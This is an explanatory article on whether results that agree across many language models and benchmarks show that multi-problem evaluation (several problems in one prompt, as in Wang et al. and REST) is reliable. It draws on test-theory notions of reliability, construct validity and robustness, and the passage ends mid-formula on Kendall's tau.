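# Reliability of aggregate evaluation across many language models and benchmarks

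## Benchmarks, multi-problem prompts, and what reliability and validity mean

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to written input, called a prompt. The same model can translate, do arithmetic, write code and classify customer reviews. Its developers cannot predict from its design how well it will do any of these tasks, so they test it, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule.

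*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the answer key. About 81% of the reviewed benchmarks use exact match at least in part. Some give partial credit, and some use another language model (17%) or people (13%) to grade answers.

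Under exact match, the score is accuracy, the share of problems the model answers correctly. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model with 1,055 correct answers scores 80%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly these problems, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar problems. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's problems are only a sample of that population. If they were independent random draws, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points with 1,319 problems and 4 points with 100 (own calculation). Two models can therefore have clearly different scores on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar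 problems in general.

### One problem or several in a prompt

In most benchmarks the tester sends each problem in a prompt of its own. This is single-problem evaluation. For a benchmark of film reviews, one prompt might read:

> Decide whether this film review is positive or negative.
>
> Review: The plot never gets going.
>
> Sentiment:

In multi-problem evaluation the tester puts several problems into one prompt and scores all the answers. The number of problems in the prompt is the task size. With a task size of three, the prompt becomes:

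> Decide whether each of these 3 film reviews is positive or negative. Give one answer per line.
>
> 1. The plot never gets going.
> 2. A warm and funny film.
> 3. Not half as dull as I had feared.
>
> Sentiments:

The instruction now appears once instead of three times, which shortens the input and saves money. The correct answers are negative, positive, positive. Suppose the model misreads the last review and returns negative, positive, negative.

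The usual score for such a prompt is per-problem accuracy: the share of the problems in a prompt that the model answers correctly, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt with n problems,

per-problem accuracy = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

where δ is 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for one that does not. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 67%. If the model gets all three right in a second prompt, its per-problem accuracy over the two prompts is 83%. A stricter rule, with credit only for a prompt without any mistake, would turn the same six answers into a score of 50%. The gentler rule has the advantage that its results sit on the same scale as ordinary accuracy. If the model classified the same six reviews correctly when each had its own prompt, the tester can subtract 83 from 100 and say that sharing a prompt cost 17 points.

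### Two kinds of pooling

Pooling several reviews in one prompt changes what the model has to do. With three reviews, the third comes after two others in the input, and the model has to give all three answers in the right order in a single output.

Researchers also pool results by averaging the accuracies of many models on many benchmarks, or by counting how often the results go in the same direction. For example, ten models tested on eight benchmarks give eighty accuracies, which can be averaged into one mean. This pooling happens after testing, so it doesn't change any of the models' answers. Researchers can do either kind of pooling without the other. They can average single-problem scores over eighty model-benchmark pairs, or test multi-problem prompts with one model on one benchmark.

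Pooling results across models and benchmarks is easy to confuse with pooling problems in one prompt, because the first is now used as evidence for the second. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) conclude from the consistency of their results across models and benchmarks that multi-problem evaluation has "reliability and fruitfulness". How far that consistency supports their conclusion depends on what one means by a reliable test.

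### Reliability

Reliability is a concept from educational and psychological testing and is much older than language models. *Tests as Measurements*, a National Academies Press chapter on school examinations, defines it as the stability or reproducibility of a test's results. Testers usually estimate it in one of three ways. They can give the same people the same test twice (retest), give two versions of equal content and difficulty and see whether the scores agree (equivalent forms), or check whether people who do well on some items in a single test also do well on similar ones (internal consistency).

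All of these carry over to language models, with some adjustments. A retest means sending the same prompts again. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so a second run can give different results. A tester can switch off the randomness, but the second run will then largely copy the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that the test is reliable. An equivalent form could be a fresh set of problems from the same source. For multi-problem evaluation, it could also be the same problems grouped into different prompts, since a sound test should not depend much on which problems appear together. For internal consistency, one can compare each model's score on the odd-numbered problems with its score on the even-numbered ones.

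Test theorists put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. They define a test taker's true score as the average over endlessly many repetitions of the test, and then

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

where the observed variance contains both the real differences between test takers and the error. Take a benchmark whose error has a standard deviation of 3 points. In a group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, its reliability is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8. In a group of near-equals, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1 (own calculation with invented figures). The benchmark has not become any noisier. There is just less difference for it to detect. A reliability coefficient therefore belongs to a test together with the group of models that took it.

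Some writers use "reliability" for a property of the AI system, but the claim about multi-problem evaluation concerns the reliability of the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) counts an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools) as reliable if, among other things, it behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task is unreliable in this sense, but a test may still measure the 70% very reliably, given enough attempts.

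### Construct validity

A reliable test can still be wrong. Suppose that a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms sees 72 every morning, and retest agreement is perfect. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, part of a statistics textbook, gives the general form:

measured value = true value + bias + random error

Reliability concerns only the last term, random error. This scale has a bias of two kilograms and no random error, so repeated weighings will not reveal the bias. Detecting it requires a second scale or an object of known weight.

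A scale that adds two kilograms to every reading has a mild fault, because the differences between people still come out right. If everyone weighed themselves in winter coats, the readings would be just as repeatable, but a thin man in a heavy coat could come out above a friend who weighs more. A prompt format that lowers one model's score by one point and another's by ten would distort comparisons between models in the same way.

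With or without coats, the scale at least measures weight. Macmillan also describes a reliable measurement of the wrong thing. In the nineteenth century Paul Broca, a professor of surgery, found that he could measure skull volume quite reliably by filling a skull with small lead shot and weighing the shot. People at the time thought that skull volume indicated intelligence, but it turned out to have no relation to intelligence or achievement.

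Intelligence, mathematical reasoning and handling several problems at once are all constructs, abilities that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended construct. *Tests as Measurements* names two main threats to it. A test may miss important parts of the construct, as a set of grade-school word problems would if it were used to test mathematics in general. Or the test may measure something besides the construct. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, mention models that are bad at writing JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require. Such models could appear incapable of a wide range of tasks only because they get the format wrong.

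Whether an error contaminates a score depends on what the tester set out to measure. Suppose the model got the third film review wrong because it lost its place in the list. This contaminates the score if the test is meant to measure sentiment classification, but it may be the kind of failure the tester was looking for if the test is meant to measure how well the model handles several problems at once. This is why, according to the National Academies Press chapter, one validates each inference from the scores and each use of them, rather than the test in the abstract.

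### Three meanings of "consistent"

Reliability means consistency, but people call results consistent for at least three different reasons. The invented figures below show how results can be consistent in one sense but not in another. They are accuracies in percent for three models on two benchmarks, with one problem per prompt and with several.

| Model | Benchmark 1, one problem | Benchmark 1, several | Benchmark 1, several, second run | Benchmark 2, one problem | Benchmark 2, several |
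|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 74 |
| B | 89 | 85 | 86 | 79 | 75 |
| C | 88 | 84 | 85 | 80 | 76 |
| Mean | 89 | 85 | 85 | 79 | 75 |

"Consistent" can mean that the average effect is the same in every model. Setting aside the second run, the results are about as consistent in this sense as they could be, because every model loses four points on each benchmark when problems share a prompt, in all six cases.

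It can also mean that models rank in the same order on every benchmark. There is none of this kind here, because Model A comes first and Model C last on Benchmark 1, and the order is reversed on Benchmark 2.

Reliability can also mean getting the same score on repetition. When the tester reruns the multi-problem prompts of Benchmark 1, model A falls from first place to last, but the mean stays at 85 and all three models still score below their single-problem accuracy. The rerun therefore reproduces the average effect but not the ranking. These figures could be enough for someone who only wants to know whether putting several problems in one prompt lowers accuracy, but they would be almost no help in choosing between A and C.

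Averages hide this last kind of variation in real data too. NIST examined a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models' results were more consistent on any given table problem than on any given argument, but the table problems differed more from one another than the arguments did.

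There are three main views on whether agreement of results across many models and benchmarks shows that multi-problem evaluation is reliable, and if so, in which of these senses. The first is that it does, because a result that recurs in different models and on different sets of problems is unlikely to be an accident of any one of them, and people expect such recurrence from a reliable method. The second is that a test is useful insofar as it separates and ranks models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, similarly warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are of no use for comparing models. The third is that scores can agree everywhere and still measure the wrong thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,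 Kearns (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are not the goal in themselves, since users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics.

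## The case that consistent results show the method is reliable

Wang and colleagues take the first of these views, treating agreement across models and benchmarks in their own results as evidence that the method is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on what they tested and which results agreed. Their test grew out of an effort to cut costs.

### From a way to save money to a test

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and they count the tokens in both the prompt and the answer. To get better answers, users often open a prompt with several solved examples. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, used twelve. With one new problem per prompt, they would have paid for the same twelve examples again for every problem. If examples and problems are about equally long, the share of a prompt that goes to new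 problems is

b / (K + b)

for K examples and b new problems. With twelve examples, that is 1 in 13 for a single problem and 6 in 18 for six. In practice, Cheng and colleagues cut the cost per problem by a factor of up to five.

With batching, the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, rose on four of ten datasets and fell on six. The changes ranged from +3.0 to −4.0 points, with an average loss of about one point (own calculation). These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they use the best batch size for each dataset, and accuracy usually fell as batches grew. On a smaller selection of five datasets, batching improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on four and the older GPT-3's on none. The changes were mostly small, but their direction depended on the model.

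Wang and colleagues repurposed the format to test how well a model handles several problems at once, and treated the savings as a side benefit. They left out the solved examples, which makes their test "zero-shot". Their first version, posted in June 2024, covered seven models and six classification benchmarks. The 2025 workshop version adds six models and twelve reasoning benchmarks.

### How they built 53,100 prompts

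In the classification benchmarks, models identify the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), the grammatical acceptability of a sentence (CoLA), the topic of a news item (AGNews), whether one text paraphrases another (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (SNLI), and whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts (WiC). Six of the reasoning benchmarks test arithmetic, four test common sense, and two test symbol manipulation, such as tracking a coin as people flip it.

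Wang and colleagues made four tasks from each classification benchmark. The three film reviews from the previous section, whose correct answers are negative, positive and positive, show how the tasks differ.

| Task | Prompts needed | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Single classification | 3 | negative / positive / positive |
| Batch classification | 1 | negative, positive, positive |
| Select all | 1 | positive: 2, 3; negative: 1 |
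| Select one | 2 | positive: 2, 3 / negative: 1 |

In the two selection tasks, the model lists the numbers of the texts in each class. "Select all" covers all the classes in one prompt, while "select one" uses a separate prompt for each class. The correct answers contain the same information as in batch classification, but unlike in batch classification, a model can put a review in both classes or in neither. It gets no credit for that review in either case.

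In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) drew 100 random sets of 100 problems from each benchmark. A five-problem prompt used the first five problems of a set, a ten-problem prompt used the first ten, and so on, up to 100 for single texts and 50 for pairs of texts. A longer prompt therefore contains every problem in a shorter one from the same set, so a change in accuracy on the shared problems cannot come from a different draw.

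For reasoning, they built two kinds of prompt. A single-source prompt has two, five or ten problems from one benchmark. A mixed-source prompt has two, four, six, eight or ten problems, each from a different benchmark. Every reasoning prompt has a plain version and a chain-of-thought version, which ends with a request to think step by step.

The total of 53,100 consists of 13,500 classification prompts, 21,600 single-source prompts and 18,000 mixed-source prompts. Many of them contain the same problems. Each set of classification problems appears in a batch prompt, in a select-all prompt and in one select-one prompt per class, and each set of reasoning problems appears twice. The 53,100 prompts therefore use only 22,800 sets of problems (own calculation), and the smaller classification sets are parts of the larger ones. This repetition is good design for comparing tasks, but it makes the total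 a better measure of the amount of testing than of its variety.

### Three advantages they claim

Wang and colleagues give three reasons to prefer this kind of test over testing one problem at a time, and none of them depends on the results.

The most important issue is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material during training. Benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the internet. A model may have seen a given film review with its label, but it is unlikely to have seen the same five reviews in the same order. The 1,821 reviews in SST-2 allow about 20 quadrillion ordered selections of five (own calculation). Combining reviews therefore protects against memory of whole prompts, but much less against memory of single problems, since a model that remembers each review's label can still use it when the reviews share a prompt.

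They also point out that the tester controls which problems go into a prompt and how many, and can see at which position an answer went wrong. The method takes little effort because it reuses existing benchmarks. Most of the work is writing the prompt template, which needs only small changes for other benchmarks.

### What happened to accuracy

Seven models did the classification tasks: Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The numbers with a B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All seven had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions.

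On average, the models classified 75.5% of the texts correctly one at a time and 72.3% in batches, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. The difference varied by model and benchmark. GPT-4 kept more than 90% of its single-problem accuracy on every benchmark and at every task size, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 57% of cases. On SNLI, almost all the models did better in batches than one at a time.

The selection tasks cost far more. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower than in batch classification when models listed all the classes in one prompt, and 32.0 points lower when they listed one class per prompt. The size of the drop varied a good deal (the standard deviations are 15.3 and 16.9 points), but the direction hardly did. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, an earlier paper on the classification tasks alone, give results for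 each model with ten problems per prompt. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Batch classification | Select all | Select one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 68.7 | 53.2 | 23.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2 | 56.8 | 38.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.4 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 73.3 | 62.4 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.4 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 66.3 |

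The order of the three tasks is the same in every row and on most individual benchmarks. Select-one accuracy is the lowest of the three in all 42 pairings of the seven models and six benchmarks. Select-all accuracy is below batch accuracy in 36 pairings, equal in one and higher in five, four of which are on the paraphrase benchmark (own count).

Listing one class per prompt is much harder than listing all the classes at once because the model can't take its first list into account when it writes the second. When a model lists positive and negative reviews in separate outputs, the two lists overlap or leave a review out more often than when it lists both in a single output.

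Only GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B did the reasoning tasks. They did about as well with several problems from a single source as with one problem at a time, though accuracy usually fell as prompts grew. Wang and colleagues left out results with fewer than 50 readable outputs. This excluded GPT-3.5's results on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, when prompts contained more than two questions. It is reasonable not to compute an accuracy from so few outputs, but rarely giving a readable answer is also a failure in a way, and the comparison omits such failures.

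For prompts that mixed problems from different benchmarks, they compared each accuracy with the one expected from single-problem prompts. For example, a model that scores 90% on one benchmark and 70% on another should get 80% on prompts with one problem from each. The models did worse than expected in 81.7% of 540 comparisons, by 13.5 points on average, and better in the other 18.3%, by 2.9 points on average. The average across all comparisons was a loss of about 10.5 points (own calculation). The 540 comparisons come from only two models, one of which was tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

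### Similar errors and no favoured position

Accuracy could stay the same in batches even if the model did the task quite differently, so Wang and colleagues also examined the errors. For 180 combinations of model, benchmark and task size, they tested whether errors were spread over the classes in the same way in single and batch prompts. For film reviews, this means checking whether negative reviews mistaken for positive ones make up a similar share of the errors in both formats. The difference was statistically significant in nine cases, or 5%.

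That is exactly the number of false alarms to expect from 180 such tests if the two formats never differed. This supports their interpretation that models make similar errors in both formats, but the test compares only the balance between the two kinds of mistake. A model could misjudge an entirely different set of reviews in batches and still pass if that balance stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues also recorded where in the prompt the errors fell. Earlier studies with long single-problem prompts had found that models use information at the beginning or end better than information in the middle. In the batch prompts, errors were spread fairly evenly, with occasional exceptions such as GPT-3.5 on prompts with 50 film reviews. This was a fair check because the problems were in random order, so no position had harder problems on average, but later studies of problem order have made the result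 less clear. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their results might differ from earlier ones because the studies measured position effects differently.

Step-by-step reasoning generally helped GPT-3.5 in multi-problem prompts, as it does with single problems, and they take this as a further sign that models can handle several problems together.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

Wang and colleagues don't explain why consistent results should indicate "reliability and fruitfulness". But there is a good argument for reliability, which philosophers of science have long worked on.

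Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of arriving at it. We trust that a table is there because sight and touch agree on where its edges are, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Suppose that each way of establishing a result has a probability p of failing. If there are m of them and they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is

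p × p × … × p = pᵐ

If three independent ways of supporting a conclusion each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. A conclusion with several independent supports is therefore safer than one that rests on the best of them alone. The biologist Richard Levins, whom Wimsatt quotes, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins was writing about mathematical models in biology, each of which makes some false assumptions. If models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions.

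Every benchmark and every language model has peculiarities. SST-2 consists of film reviews, some of them mislabeled. Vicuna can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time. If one model loses accuracy on one benchmark, any such peculiarity might be the cause. These explanations become much less plausible if the loss recurs with other models on news items and sentence pairs.

Random error in a mean also shrinks as the number of measurements grows. An accuracy of 80% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, from the previous section. The mean of 42 such accuracies, if they are independent, has a standard error of 4/√42, or about 0.6 points (own calculation). A three-point loss that would be hard to see in one score would therefore be easy to see in the mean.

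Wimsatt gives an example from space photography that shows a benefit and a drawback of averaging. To get clear pictures of Mars, scientists combined many weak images. Random noise cancelled out, and the planet's features, which were in the same place every time, grew stronger. But Deimos, a moon of Mars, was moving, so the procedure removed it along with the noise. The scientists got it back only because they knew it was there and adjusted the program. Averaging over models likewise preserves what the models have in common and hides an effect that is strong in one of them and absent in the rest. This suited Wang and colleagues, who were looking for general patterns and say in the first version of their paper that variation between models and between benchmarks was not their focus.

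### The strongest form of the argument

Repetition alone is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because a flawed method, like the biased bathroom scale, can give the same wrong answer every time. Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined* that philosophers have usually tried to explain the value of using different methods in terms of probabilistic independence. Considering rival explanations can also help, since a new test is most valuable when it could have ruled out a rival that the earlier tests did not.

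By that standard, the drop on the selection tasks is the best evidence, because Wang and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations for it in their earlier 2025 paper.

To check whether the models could list numbers, Wang and colleagues replaced every news item in the AGNews prompts with its correct label, which left nothing to classify. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then came close to 100%, and the average of all seven models was slightly higher than in batch classification. The models could list and classify separately but did worse when they had to do both.

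The models may also have been too familiar with the benchmarks from training. To test this, the researchers made a new benchmark from 1,000 pairs of film reviews, in which models had to judge whether both reviews in a pair have the same sentiment. The results followed the same pattern, although only the question was new, since the reviews came from SST-2.

The models may also have needed to see how to do the task, but the results on this are mixed. Wang and colleagues gave the models a worked example that first classifies ten texts and then lists their numbers. Average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.6% on select one and from 65.1% to 66.1% on select all, still well below the 74.3% for batch classification. For the two strongest models, though, the gap on select all nearly closed. GPT-4 reached 81.8%, against 81.9% in batch classification, and Llama-3 70B reached 79.2%, against 79.4%. With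 two solved examples on the grammar benchmark, the models on average scored higher on select all (70.7%) than on batch classification (67.8%), mainly because the examples made batch classification worse.

The drop on select one remains under all of these changes. The drop on select all also appears across models, benchmarks and datasets, but it depends partly on whether the prompt contains examples. This dependence casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' tentative interpretation of the drop as a sign of an inherent limit of language models, but it does not make the drop an accident of measurement.

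If multi-problem prompts produced little more than noise, select-one accuracy would be above batch accuracy about as often as below it. The probability that 42 independent pairs would all fall in the observed direction by luck is about 1 in 4 trillion (own calculation). Models from one developer, tested on the same problems, are not independent in this way, but even a much smaller number of independent results would make pure noise a poor explanation. The results therefore reflect something stable, whatever it is. This is good evidence that the average effect is reproducible, in the sense used in the previous section.

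The argument that the method is fruitful is more direct. The method has revealed two weaknesses that single-problem prompts could not have shown. Models lose accuracy when they must list texts by class, and when problems from different sources share a prompt. These findings do not settle what the scores mean, since high accuracy in one format and low accuracy in the selection tasks cannot both be direct measures of the same ability.

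### How much they tested

The abstract mentions 13 models and 18 benchmarks, which would make 234 pairs. Wang and colleagues tested about a third of them (own calculation).

| Models | Benchmarks | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 7 instruction-tuned models | 6 classification | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B, both among the 7 | 12 reasoning | 24 |
| 6 further models | 2 (CoLA and coin flips) | 12 |
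| Total | | 78 of 234 |

Only the classification block fully tests several models on several benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used two models for reasoning, citing their budget and how consistent the classification results had been. The budget is a good reason. Relying on consistency is harder to justify, because it assumes that what held for classification would also hold for reasoning, and the paper then counts the reasoning results towards the overall consistency. With two models, there was also little opportunity for results to disagree.

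Wang and colleagues tested six further models to find out what makes multi-problem prompts work, and the agreement does not hold across these models. On the grammar benchmark, with five sentences per prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did almost as well as with single sentences (64.4% against 66.6%), but the untuned version of Llama-3 8B fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. The other four could hardly do the task. A small GPT-3 model fell from 63.0% to zero. Two of the three FLAN-T5 models, which had scored 76% and 80% on single sentences, gave one answer where the prompt asked for five, and the largest FLAN-T5 model scored 4%. On the coin-flip problems, much of the output made no sense, and Wang and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from it.

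These failures narrow the claim but don't refute the robustness argument. The consistent classification results cover only seven instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024. Wimsatt considers finding out where a result stops holding, and explaining why, to be part of the analysis. Wang and colleagues did some of this when they identified instruction tuning as probably the most important factor.

Wimsatt also describes "illusory robustness", in which methods that researchers wrongly believe to be independent agree because they share a source of error. Here every model received prompts from the same templates, and every benchmark went through the same procedure, so agreement among the results cannot rule out an error from the templates or the procedure.

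Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations. They say that cost, time and space restricted the number of models and benchmarks, that they inherit any errors in the existing benchmarks, and that they cannot guarantee that the results would hold if the prompts changed slightly.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence on the last point. Their earlier 2025 paper compares the final templates for the selection tasks with different ones used in early experiments. The two versions are close to what test theorists call equivalent forms. Average accuracy on select one was 38.5% with the early templates and 40.4% with the final ones, and on select all it was 59.2% and 60.2%. Most models' scores also barely changed, but GPT-3.5 rose from 28.3% to 41.4% on select one, moving from sixth to third among the seven models.

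## The case that a good test is one that separates and ranks models

Changing only the template moved GPT-3.5 from sixth place to third among the seven models. This is a problem for anyone who has to pick one of them, because they need the right order, even if they don't need exact scores.

On this view, a benchmark is trustworthy if it separates models and ranks them usefully, whatever the absolute scores mean. According to Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, close to half of the widely used benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. If every model scores between 95% and 97%, there is little difference left to detect. The usual remedy is to write harder problems, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper one is to keep the old problems and put more of them in each prompt.

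### How REST joins questions

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, did this with large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Each of their prompts consists of consecutive problems from a benchmark, and after the last problem the sequence starts again at the first. With a benchmark of five problems and a task size of three (a "stress level" of three, in their terms), the five prompts contain these problems:

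- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 3, 4
- 3, 4, 5
- 4, 5, 1
- 5, 1, 2

Every problem appears three times, once in each position, so none has the advantage of always coming first. But the rotation does not change which problems appear together, and problem 4 always comes directly after problem 3 unless it comes first.

In general, a benchmark of N problems gives N prompts at any task size s. The accuracy at that task size is

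accuracy(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/s) Σⱼ δᵢⱼ

where i runs over the N prompts, j runs over the s positions in a prompt, and δᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary per-problem accuracy, and because all prompts are the same size, it equals the number of correct answers divided by N × s. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, gives 500 prompts and 4,500 answers at a task size of nine.

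A model's REST score on a benchmark is its average accuracy over four task sizes, which are smaller for harder benchmarks. The sizes are 3, 6, 9 and 12 for GSM8K, and 3, 5, 7 and 9 for MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems. They are 2, 3, 4 and 5 for AIME24 and AIME25 (both from a harder mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). Reasoning models could write up to about 32,000 tokens per prompt, and other models up to 8,000. Pan and colleagues ran every test on the three small contest sets, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, eight times and averaged the results.

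The 2025 version covers 34 models and 7 benchmarks. In the version for ACL, a leading conference on language processing, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026) refer to "more than 30" models and 9 benchmarks. In the new abstract, they still credit REST with "stronger discriminative power" than existing benchmarks. They omit the earlier claim that REST better reflects real-world reasoning demands, and they name two neglected abilities that REST tests, down from three in the first version.

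### Near-equals that come apart

The 2025 version includes four models that Pan and colleagues accessed through an API, an online interface for programs. The table shows their accuracies in percent. The mathematics columns are averages over five benchmarks, and "several" means the REST score.

| Model | Mathematics, one problem | Mathematics, several | Science, one problem | Science, several | Coding, one problem | Coding, several |
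|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 40.8 |
| o4-mini | 86.7 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 86.5 | 50.4 | 78.8 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 48.3 |
| o3-mini | 86.3 | 55.5 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 60.2 | 48.4 |

The four models score within about one point of each other on single mathematics problems, but more than 21 points separate the first from the last when each prompt contains several problems. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would have a strong reason to prefer DeepSeek-R1 to Gemini based on the multi-problem scores, but no reason based on the single-problem scores.

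The near-tie arises partly because averaging offsets differences on individual benchmarks. On single problems, o4-mini led DeepSeek-R1 by 80.0% to 68.8% on AIME25, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 97.0% to 90.0% on MATH500. REST's effect on the gaps also depends on the benchmark. The gap between the best and worst of the four models grows from 7.5 to 35.2 points on AMC23, stays at about 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and shrinks from 7.0 to 4.9 points on GSM8K (own calculation).

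REST can even remove differences between weaker models on hard problems. Twelve models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 4.7 and 50.9% on LiveCodeBench problems given one at a time, but between 0.2 and 14.5% under REST. Four of them fell from about 38%, where they were within two points of each other, to between 2.5 and 4.7%, which leaves hardly any correct answers to compare. Combining problems therefore helps most when scores were close to the maximum, and can push scores close to zero when a benchmark was already hard.

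REST also changes the order of models. AReaL-boba-RL-7B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On single MATH500 problems it scores 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for the original model. Under REST it scores lower than the original, 60.8% to 66.8%, and at the largest task size, nine, the scores are 38.1% and 49.4%. Light-R1-7B-DS, which started from the same model but learned from example solutions, also scores slightly higher than the original on single problems (93.2%) and lower under REST (61.7%).

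The two-point lead on single problems amounts to ten problems out of 500. Its standard error is about 1.5 points if the two scores are independent, so the lead could well be luck (own calculation). In that case REST separated two models that had been tied, which is less dramatic than reversing their order but still useful. Luck is much less likely to explain the reversal between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The DeepSeek model wins by 83.4% to 73.0% on single MATH500 problems but loses by 42.5% to 53.9% under REST.

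Ranking the 34 models by their average over the five mathematics benchmarks puts 116 of the 561 pairs (21%, own count) in a different order under REST than on single problems. Anyone who cares about rankings therefore has to know which of the two orders to believe.

### Why order might matter more than level

REST scores are far below single-problem scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt would not consider such a drop an objection in itself. He sets out his position in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus writes that Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

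Hardt accepts the standard complaints about benchmarks: researchers tune their models to the test, competition invites gaming, and results often fail to carry over to the real world. He still thinks benchmarks have driven progress, and he attributes this to the fact that model rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, although absolute scores do not, even between similar datasets. He concludes that "model rankings—rather than model evaluations—are the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

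The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. ImageNet, the benchmark behind the boom in neural networks in the 2010s, tests whether a model can name what is in a photograph. CIFAR-10 does the same with tiny images from ten classes, and models rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images as different from ImageNet as they could make it in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo describes an earlier study in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the best models on the old test were still the best on the new one.

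Koyejo compares such a benchmark to a bad thermometer but a good compass. A compass is enough for a developer who wants to know whether this week's version improves on last week's. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs the score's absolute level to be meaningful, and Koyejo calls a measure with that property a certificate. Practitioners seem to make the same distinction. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues, everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

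Hardt does not think that the image results carry over easily to language models. If they did, one could ignore the drop under REST and look only at the ranking. One problem is that language models learn from huge collections of web text that differ between developers, so a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". Another is that language benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top.

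Cramming is also a problem for tests that put several questions in one prompt. Outsiders rarely know how much training a model has had on such prompts, and it is unlikely that all 34 models in REST had the same amount.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried to remove this advantage in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first released in 2025). They gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing the models on it.

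Zhang and colleagues used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that each came with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models. Each went through the training examples five times at three different learning rates, and they kept the version that did best on a separate set of problems. They then ranked the models on each benchmark before and after this training.

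To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

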